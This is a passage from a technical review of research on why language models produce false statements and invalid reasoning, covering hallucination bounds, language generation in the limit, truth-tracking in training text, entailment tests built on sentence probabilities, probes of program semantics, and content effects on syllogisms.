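where s is the share of examples that contain the only answer to their question, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose there are a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the two correction terms come to about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.9%. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20%.

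In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which, as expected, the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training text. They also lowered this rate by making the model less calibrated. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate in some cases.

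The argument depends on the facts being arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala assume that, after training, all the statements missing from the text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, less so if that person eats the same lunch every day, and plainly wrong for arithmetic. A model that has never seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 can work it out from a rule learned from other examples. Kalai and Vempala therefore see "no statistical reason" for a model to make errors on systematic facts.

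Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that under the same assumption, a model can almost never avoid errors by giving up calibration. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true and that a million statements are missing from the training text. Each missing statement then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, so a model will almost certainly write some falsehoods unless it only repeats statements from the training text.

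This conclusion does not carry over to systematic matters. A pocket calculator, for example, gives correct answers to sums that nobody has written down before. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, because a program that uses a calculator and a database of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce its errors while it continues to produce new statements.

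### Other sources of error in proofs

Whether a proof step is valid depends systematically on what its premises and conclusion mean, and the same rules apply to steps that nobody has written before. The bound for facts seen once therefore gives no reason to expect invalid steps, which need a different explanation. It is also consistent with models having proved new theorems. Proofs do contain some arbitrary facts, such as what Lemma 4.2 of a little-read paper states. A model could easily get such a fact wrong and then reason validly from a lemma that doesn't exist.

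A model may make errors because it fits the rule badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, older language models that predict each word from only the two words before it. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give the same probabilities for the next word in each. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only two continuations, the model's error rate is at least 50%, however much correct text it trains on. The imaginary model with two circuits has a similar defect, since it cannot distinguish "if" from "if and only if".

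A model may also err because it has learned a rule poorly, even though it could represent it, or because it needs more steps to apply the rule. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a poor model for this task, since the information needed to answer was available, unlike an unrecorded birthday.

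Errors also arise when a problem is too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues imagine training text in which people ask for a coded message to be decrypted and always receive the right answer. The answers follow a systematic rule, but without the secret key, no efficient program can tell a correct decryption from a random one. A calibrated model will therefore give a wrong answer nearly every time. It will seldom respond "I don't know", because the requests in its training text were always answered correctly.

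Something similar probably happens with proofs. A proof can be easy to check but very hard to find, and authors seldom publish their failed attempts, so in mathematical writing the word "Proof" is nearly always followed by a proof. A base model that cannot find the argument still has to predict what comes next, and the most plausible continuation is text that looks like a proof. Training on correct text does not prevent this, and the absence of failed attempts may make it more likely. Later training could teach the model to stop and admit that it has no proof. However, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the paper in *Nature*, argues that common ways of grading models reward guessing instead.

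### Validity and breadth

The model that wrote only five valid strings avoided errors by leaving out half of what it could have written. Researchers have also studied whether an algorithm must leave out some valid strings to avoid errors, even with unlimited examples and computing time.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, treat the problem as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and the algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one. After each reveal, the algorithm must produce a new string without being told whether that string belongs to K. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K. For proofs, each candidate could be the set of all proofs that follow a particular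 rulebook, and the algorithm would see only proofs that are correct under the rulebook the adversary chose.

Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that an algorithm often cannot work out from examples which language is the true one. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and another contains only strings of even length. If every example has an even length, both remain possible. But the algorithm can produce a valid string without identifying the language, because any string of even length belongs to both.

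Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a strategy of this kind works for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), their algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and takes its strings from a candidate far along the chain. Eventually K is in the chain and the algorithm takes its strings from K or a subset of K, so they are all valid. However, the algorithm may draw on smaller and smaller parts of K and never produce most of what K contains.

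Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this trade-off between validity and breadth is often unavoidable. If no algorithm can identify the true language K from examples, then no generator in a large class, which includes programs that write one token at a time, can eventually produce every unseen string of K and nothing else. Otherwise, one could identify K by checking which strings the generator could produce. When an algorithm also sees strings labelled as not belonging to K, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for using feedback in post-training.

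Full breadth is very demanding because missing even one string counts as failure. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measured what fraction of K an algorithm covers, and found an algorithm that stays valid and always covers a fraction greater than zero. They later raised the guaranteed fraction to one half, according to Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up half of K.

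Panigrahi and colleagues also studied algorithms that keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections of languages, generation is possible only if the permitted error rate is high enough. But allowing errors doesn't always let an algorithm cover more of the language. For one collection, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but no algorithm can guarantee covering more than a zero fraction of the language, whatever error rate is allowed.

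These theorems do not imply that a model must write invalid proofs. Pretraining favours covering the whole range of mathematical writing, even if this leads to some invalid proofs, because cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for treating text in the training data as nearly impossible. But proving a theorem takes only one valid proof, so a developer who mainly wants correct proofs can give up some of that range.

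## When training text separates correct from incorrect reasoning

A model predicts mathematical text better if it can tell edited lecture notes from a homework forum, because valid steps are more common in the notes. If an author who has made one mistake is more likely to make another, the model can also improve its predictions by tracking whether earlier statements were correct.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues call the assumption behind this the **truth co-occurrence hypothesis**. It holds that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a writer who claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

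### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in a dataset that Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in *MAVEN-FACT* (2024). Its labels record whether each event mentioned in an article certainly happened, certainly did not happen, or only may have happened. Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the certain labels, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these labels fell at random, the probability that two event mentions from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

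This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a certain-false label means that an event did not happen according to the article, not that the article makes a false claim. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a driver brakes but cannot stop in time, and "stop" is labeled certain-false even though the sentence may be accurate. The annotation rules also required annotators to give an event's preconditions the same label if the event certainly did not happen, which could produce some clustering by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took them from Wikipedia for the parent dataset, *MAVEN*, and most statements on Wikipedia are presumably true.

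Even at face value, the clustering is slight. If one mention in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is certain-false rises from about 2% to about 4%. On average, knowing one mention's label removes about 0.2% of the uncertainty about another's. The difference between a physics journal and a conspiracy forum is probably much larger, but this dataset does not measure it.

### How much a hidden truth bit can save

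Suppose every training text makes two statements about unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements give the right answer. Otherwise, each gives an answer picked at random from n possibilities. A single hidden bit, T, determines whether the whole text is truthful. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much using T improves a model's prediction of the second answer, assuming the model has already memorised the right answers.

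If n is large, a model that ignores T should give the right answer a probability of about ρ and each wrong answer about (1 − ρ)/n. Its average loss is then

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln [(1 − ρ)/n] = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln n

A model that uses T has no loss on truthful texts, because it can be certain of the right answer. On the other texts, it can only treat all n answers as equally likely, which costs ln n. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln n, so using T saves

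H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln (1 − ρ)

This quantity is the **binary entropy** of ρ, which measures the uncertainty about T. The saving is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half of the texts are truthful. It falls to 0.056 nats when 99% are truthful and to zero when all are.

A model saves the full H(ρ) only if it can work out T from the first statement. This is nearly always possible here, because a randomly chosen answer is seldom right. In real text, careful authors make occasional mistakes and unreliable authors are often right, so one statement is weaker evidence about T and the saving is smaller.

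As with the homework forum, better prediction does not always mean more correct answers, because a model that tracks T lowers the probability of the right second answer after a false first statement.

### Memorisation before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on such texts. In their main experiment there were 512 subjects and 512 possible answers, and 99% of the texts were truthful. Learning took place in two phases:

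1. **Memorisation.** Within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, the model learned the right answers. It gave them a probability close to 1, even after a false first statement.
2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a simple classifier could read T from the model's internal state. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

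The order makes sense, because a model cannot recognise a wrong answer until it has learned the right one. When a larger share of the texts was truthful, the second phase came later and there was less to gain from T. The phase still occurred when 99.9% of the texts were truthful, but not when all of them were.

A simplified version of the network adds a vector (a list of numbers) for the first subject to another for the stated answer. If the answer is right, parts of the two vectors cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains in the shorter one, including the signal for the second answer. The network therefore predicts the second answer with more confidence after a true statement than after a false one.

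Larger models trained on ordinary text show some of the same behaviour. The probability Llama-3-8B gave to the correct end of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training. Between step 10,000 and the end, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 55% to 88%, and the difference in its uncertainty after false and true contexts grew from 0.29 to 0.52. But the two phases overlapped, and there was no evidence that rescaling produced the separation, so the larger model may use a different mechanism.

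In the toy experiments, "true" means only that an answer is the most frequent one for its subject in the training text. If nearly all the texts named Lyon as the capital of France, Lyon would count as true and Paris as false. The statements also have no logical connections to each other. The experiments therefore show how a model can learn to track agreement with facts it has memorised, but not how it could judge a proof step it has never seen.

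### Authors who are reliable across topics

An earlier version of the idea used arithmetic, which is closer to reasoning. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small models on equations by imaginary authors, with the author's name in front of each equation. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, the result for 3 and 2 would usually be 5 from a truthful author and 1 from an untruthful author.

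For some authors, the training text left out one operator, and Joshi and colleagues tested what the model predicted for it. The result depended on the other authors:

- If they were truthful or untruthful across all operators, the model extended this pattern. It favoured the true result for a truthful author and the false result for an untruthful one.
- If each was truthful about a different set of operators, there was no clear pattern. The model even favoured false results for the most truthful of the tested authors, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about the missing operator.

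A model trained to predict text can favour correct text on a new topic if authors' reliability carries over from one topic to another and the model can distinguish reliable authors from unreliable ones. Mathematical writing probably meets the first condition fairly well, since someone who checks their algebra is likely to check their geometry too. The second is harder to meet because real text does not label its authors by reliability.

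Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on truthful answers to questions that often attract false ones. In human evaluation, its share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 32% to 58%. They note that the model could have learned a shortcut, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and the right answer is often "no".

Correct text can also have an advantage if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of a set of facts. A model trained on their writing could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. For two experts, a theorem states that the condition for the model to beat both is that, on average, the expert who answers a question better also answers it more often. The right answer then has the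 advantage of appearing more often, so the result is consistent with the argument that the best predictor copies its training text.

### Equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions

In these experiments, a model can identify correct text from neighbouring statements, the author's name or how often a statement appears. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether models prefer correct solutions without such clues. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one.

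Consider the problem of simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for which the correct answer is 2x + 15. Krestnikov used two kinds of error:

- A **random error** replaces a step with a plausible but wrong calculation. The solution might end with 2x + 11, for instance, and the next problem would have an unrelated mistake.
- A **coherent error** comes from one false rule that applies to every problem of the same type. With the rule a(b + c) = ab + c, the first step gives 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

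Since correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, the predictor with the lowest cross-entropy gives each kind a total probability of 50%. Copying therefore does not explain a total probability above 50% for correct solutions.

Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. This **pairwise test** is biased if an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten incorrect solutions. Each comparison is then 50% to 5% in favor of the correct solution, even though the model is equally likely to write an incorrect one.

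Krestnikov removed this bias by listing every error that his program could produce for each problem and adding up their probabilities. The **summed share** of the correct solution is

P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all listed errors]

In the example with ten errors, it is exactly 50%. The table gives results for four model sizes, each averaged over four training runs. Each problem had on average 12 possible random errors, but only one coherent error.

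| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution wins pairwise test | Random errors: summed share | Coherent error: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a real advantage over random errors, but its summed share is only 9 percentage points above the neutral value, while the pairwise test puts the advantage at 37 points. A second set of problems, each of which appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave a similar summed share of 59.4% at that size.

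The low shares of the smaller models do not show that they prefer errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a related set of problems without errors. The summed share there was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest model gave a lot of probability to wrong answers it had never seen. The measure is therefore too low for small models and could hide a weak preference for correct solutions.

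No model preferred the correct solution to one with a coherent error. The shares of 43.5% to 48.8% were below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

### Probabilities and written answers

The best predictor would give correct solutions exactly 50% of the time rather than 59%. Its loss on the choice between right and wrong would be about 0.016 nats lower, so cross-entropy does not reward the model's preference for correct solutions. This preference probably arises because the model learns the correct rules more easily than thousands of unrelated mistakes, and such a small penalty does little to correct the imbalance during training.

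The effects of random and coherent errors differ more in what the models write. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most probable next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Choosing the most probable token filters out many scattered errors, as in the majority vote among experts, but a single coherent error can be as probable as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature can also filter out the mistakes of a single expert who sometimes answers at random.

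Frequency still matters when the errors are coherent. In pairwise tests of the smallest models, the false solution won 72% of the time when it made up 60% of the training text, and 90% when it made up 80%. The bias described above does not affect these figures, because there was only one false solution. The correct solution did better when the errors were random. With four different errors for each correct solution, copying the training frequencies would give the correct one a 20% share, but its summed share was 36%, or 31% for solutions of equal length.

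### Two tests of a compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation was that models favour whatever is easier to compress. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a short code for the training text. A correct rule is short and covers many problems, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A coherent false rule may be as short as the correct one, in which case compression would not favour either. If this explanation is right, a false system that takes longer to describe should be at a greater disadvantage.

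His first test used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise tests from 47% to 79%, and an earlier version of the paper used this jump as its main evidence. But the pairwise figure rose only because the models divided their probability among more errors. The summed share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it fell to 38.7% while the pairwise figure reached 90%.

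The second test used a single false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a fixed table to the correct product. A longer table takes more information to describe. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest models. Its summed share against all the errors the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Neither experiment supports the idea that longer false rules are at a greater disadvantage. Both now serve as negative controls that show how a biased measure can create an apparent effect.

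The one-entry table is an exception to the main result. It adds the same number to every product, which makes it a coherent false rule. Yet the correct solution had an advantage over it at every model size, with 62.6% in the smallest models and 55.6% in the largest. Solution length does not explain this. The rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the calculation correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter. Some coherent errors are evidently at a disadvantage, but it is not yet clear which ones.

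Krestnikov withdrew three claims he made in the first version of his paper: that the preference for correct solutions grows with the length of the false system's description, that coherent errors push the correct solution below 50%, and that the preference exists at every model size.

### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment supports a different explanation, that what matters is whether a model can predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov kept the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed the rule for choosing one in the training text. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error. In others, the choice depended on several digits, which is harder to learn, or on the sum of all the numbers, which the models never learned. The table shows the summed share on new problems for models with 474 million parameters.

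| How the training text selected the error | Summed share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct solution had an advantage only where the model could not predict the error. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. At the largest size, the share was 56.6% for random selection, 43.7% for selection by one digit, and 49.3% against a single coherent rule.

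The 43.4% does not prove that these models preferred the false system. The correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the error that the training text selected. When all the listed errors were included, much of the remaining probability was on the other errors. The models may have been less confident in their arithmetic. The versions also used different problems, so differences in difficulty could have contributed.

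### From toy corpora to real text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the coherent version, he replaced names consistently, such as "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent falsehoods. Random replacements gave about 70%, but this figure cannot be interpreted because each paragraph has so many possible false versions that even a model with no preference for the truth would favor the original in nearly every pair. The coherent result is also less certain because the altered paragraphs were longer on average, and too few pairs had equal lengths to properly check whether length affected it.

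The preference against random errors may also depend on the network's design. At about 415 million parameters, models with a newer design had a summed share of 56.8%, while those with the older GPT-2 design had 51.2%, barely distinguishable from no preference. Among the newer models, the preference did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by late-2026 standards and were trained on problems that a program generated from templates, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading models.

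Real mathematics also differs from these problem sets because its rules are connected. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 11 for 3(2 + 5), while adding first gives 21. If the training text often contains both calculations, a model could learn that the false rule leads to conflicts. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding calculations that checked the false rules' results. In the smallest models, the correct solution's success in pairwise tests rose from 47% to 71%. He did not measure the summed share, so this may be another artefact, but the idea deserves a proper test. A misconception would be harder to filter out if the training text never included such a check, for instance because the same textbooks always repeat the misconception.

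Experiments with larger, already trained models suggest that they can tolerate a fair number of flawed examples. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes further training on model-written solutions, some of which contained invented formulas or incorrect lemmas and ended in wrong answers. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, accuracy on reasoning problems was 5 percentage points lower than with solutions that all reached the right answer, and it fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions increased. These models had already learned much mathematics, so the result does not show what they would have learned from flawed text alone.

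Systematic errors are the greater concern for pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that base models copy, including common misconceptions.

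## What trained models represent about entailment and validity

Text alone may not contain enough information for a model to learn which statements follow from which, even when prediction rewards the model for separating correct text from incorrect text. Linguists have argued about this for years, and researchers have also looked for traces of entailment and validity in the probabilities and internal states of trained models.

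### Can form alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only form, so in their view it gives a learner too little evidence about what the forms relate to.

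Bender and Koller (2020) describe a thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how the second speaker will reply to the first. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in the second speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the first speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because the second speaker often said that. But when a bear attacks and the first speaker asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected those words with real bears or sticks.

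In another example, closer to logic, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does with an input. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to work out a program's output. They accept that real code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, but argue that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

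*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition settles much of the dispute in advance, because if meaning is a link between forms and intentions, a system that handles only forms lacks it by definition. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the claim about evidence, arguing that models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, develop a similar geometry of concepts, so text statistics can indirectly encode some information about the world.

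The octopus argument is weaker for validity than for meaning in general. The octopus's inability to pick out a coconut would not stop it from inferring "this floats" from "all coconuts float" and "this is a coconut". The inference is valid whatever "coconut" refers to, as long as the word refers to the same things both times. The octopus would need to learn how words such as "all" and "not" contribute to entailment, and it could do so only if text contains enough information.

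### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that an ideal model's probabilities determine which sentences entail which, under certain assumptions about writers. Their ideal model matches the distribution of text exactly. In the simplest version of the proof, each writer has a complete picture of how things are and picks at random among the sentences true in it. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), meaning that a writer who has just written x is as likely to add y as to repeat x.

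Suppose each writer believes that John has a specific number of cats, either zero, one, two or three, and that these four beliefs are equally common. A writer can write x, "John has at least two cats", write y, "John has at least one cat", or stop. Each writer chooses at random among the options open to them.

- **Does x entail y?** Half of the writers believe that John has two or three cats. They have three options at each step, so they write x and then y with a probability of 1/9. The other writers never write x. So p(xy) is 1/18, or 0.056, and p(xx) is the same. The test correctly finds that x entails y.
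- **Does y entail x?** The probability p(yx) is also 0.056, but p(yy) is 0.118, because writers who believe that John has one cat can repeat y but cannot add x. The test correctly finds that y does not entail x.

Real writers do not choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also consider "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of producing it. A sentence that the listener could already infer tells them nothing new, so these speakers seldom write it. For them, x entails y exactly when

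p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares how often speakers add y after x with how often they stop there. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself, when repeating y is certainly redundant. The two sides are equal if y is just as redundant after x.

For example, suppose that for every 1,000 texts that stop after "I have a cat", one other text repeats the sentence. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so for every 1,000 texts that stop after "I have two cats", one other text should continue with "I have a cat". "One is orange" adds information, so it might follow "I have two cats" 50 times for every 1,000 stops, but follow itself only once. The logarithm of the left side divided by the right side is 0 for "I have a cat" and ln 50, or about 3.9, for "One is orange".

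The test needs very accurate probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that if these came from counting sentences, testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on, and testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the formula depends on p(yy), the probability of a sentence appearing twice in a row. People so rarely repeat a sentence this way that training does little to make the model's estimate of p(yy) accurate. Merrill and colleagues later added an erratum because the test can also wrongly report entailment for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

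The theorem also assumes that the writers' beliefs are always consistent and that they never draw an invalid conclusion, though they may be wrong about the world. It therefore shows that text by perfectly logical writers contains enough information to recover entailment. Human text also contains fallacies, which change the probabilities that the test relies on. Merrill and colleagues prove a more general result that covers any writers whose text would have different probabilities if the entailments were different, but that proof doesn't provide a test or show that a computer could carry one out.

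### The same test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the Gricean test to models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with 117 million to 70 billion parameters. They used four large collections of sentence pairs with entailment labels and smaller sets that each tested one construction. The models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. But on the four large collections, entailed pairs had higher scores than the others, the reverse of what the theory predicts. This effect was generally stronger in models that predicted text better. Pairs that depended on "and" and "or" followed the theory's prediction, and pairs that depended on numbers mostly did too.

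The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. To check this, the researchers took six-sentence passages from books, news, reviews and other sources and looked for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. The share of such cases ranged from 0.24% in the Wikipedia sample to 1.88% in the sample from one news collection. They estimated that the share for Gricean speakers would be at most about 0.005%. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, such as a restaurant reviewer insisting that the fruit in a beer was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one example, a Wikipedia article argues that an extinct animal does not belong to one group and concludes that it very likely belongs to another.

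Repetition alone does not seem to explain the reversal. The researchers derived a version of the test that should cancel out the effect of speakers repeating themselves in case a listener misses something, and its results were still reversed. They prefer an explanation based on arguments. After a good explanation x, a conclusion y is easier to take in, so people bother to state it even though it follows from what they have said. If Δ(x, y) is the amount by which x reduces the effort of processing y, the score becomes

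E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E(x, y) is the score in the original theory. When x explains y well, the second term can be large enough to reverse the result. Merrill and colleagues call this account preliminary. It doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow the original pattern, and errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

If the account is right, people often write a sentence because it follows from the previous ones, and models pick up on this. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that an entailed sentence often shares words with its premise, and that overlap alone could make it more probable. The tests on passive sentences are some evidence against this. After "Olivia saw Mia", both "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" reuse the premise's words, but only the first is entailed, and the reversed test still detected entailment in pairs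 like these.

### Programs with altered meanings

Probabilities don't show how a model arrives at its predictions. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) examines the internal states of a model trained on Karel, a simple teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. The programs used five commands, each with a fixed meaning: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

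They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs. Before each program, the text showed five grids as they were before it ran and the same five grids afterwards, but never where the robot was in between. After training, the model received new sets of grids and wrote a program that produced the right results 92.4% of the time. For the first half of training, it wrote repetitive programs that seldom worked. It then learned to write varied, typical-looking programs, but its accuracy rose from 25% to over 90% only in the last quarter of training.

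Jin and Rinard then trained **probes**, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal state. As the model wrote each command, the probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The most powerful probe averaged 82.3% accuracy.

This does not yet show that the model tracked the robot, because the model might have stored only the starting grids and the list of commands, and the probe might have learned what the commands do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands but kept the programs and the model's internal states the same. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, every command changed meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They worked out where the robot would have gone under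 the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same states. If the states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the originals.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

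The new probes did worse in every case, which suggests that the model represented something about the original meanings. As Jin and Rinard expected, the drop was small when only left and right were swapped, because the new route is often a mirror image of the old one and a probe can convert one into the other. The control may have a gap, because the model's input also included the final grids, which came from the original meanings. If the model's internal states included a copy of these grids, that copy could have helped the original probes more than the new ones.

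The experiment answers part of Bender and Koller's argument, because the model learned to use the example inputs and outputs just by predicting the next token, though nobody had equipped it to interpret them. The experiment does not show that a model can learn what programs do from code alone, since the training text, unlike their Java example, included those inputs and outputs.

### Validity and believable conclusions

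Ordinary language is harder, partly because people's judgments of an argument depend on whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a **content effect**. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard showed that people often accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable. (A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "all dogs are canines" and "no canines are cats".) In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models.

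In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) studied how models represent validity and plausibility internally. They call a statement plausible if it is true in the real world, not if it is a probable continuation of a text. They built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 combinations of premises, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. One valid syllogism goes from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" to the false conclusion "some dogs are cats". An invalid one goes from "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats" to the true conclusion "some dogs are canines".

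Ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to label each argument as valid or invalid. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

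When the model answered immediately, a false conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 percentage points, and a true conclusion lowered its accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.5 points. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average of these two differences, which is 0.35 here. A score of 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it completely determines the answer. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and from about 0 to 0.15 after a chain of thought.

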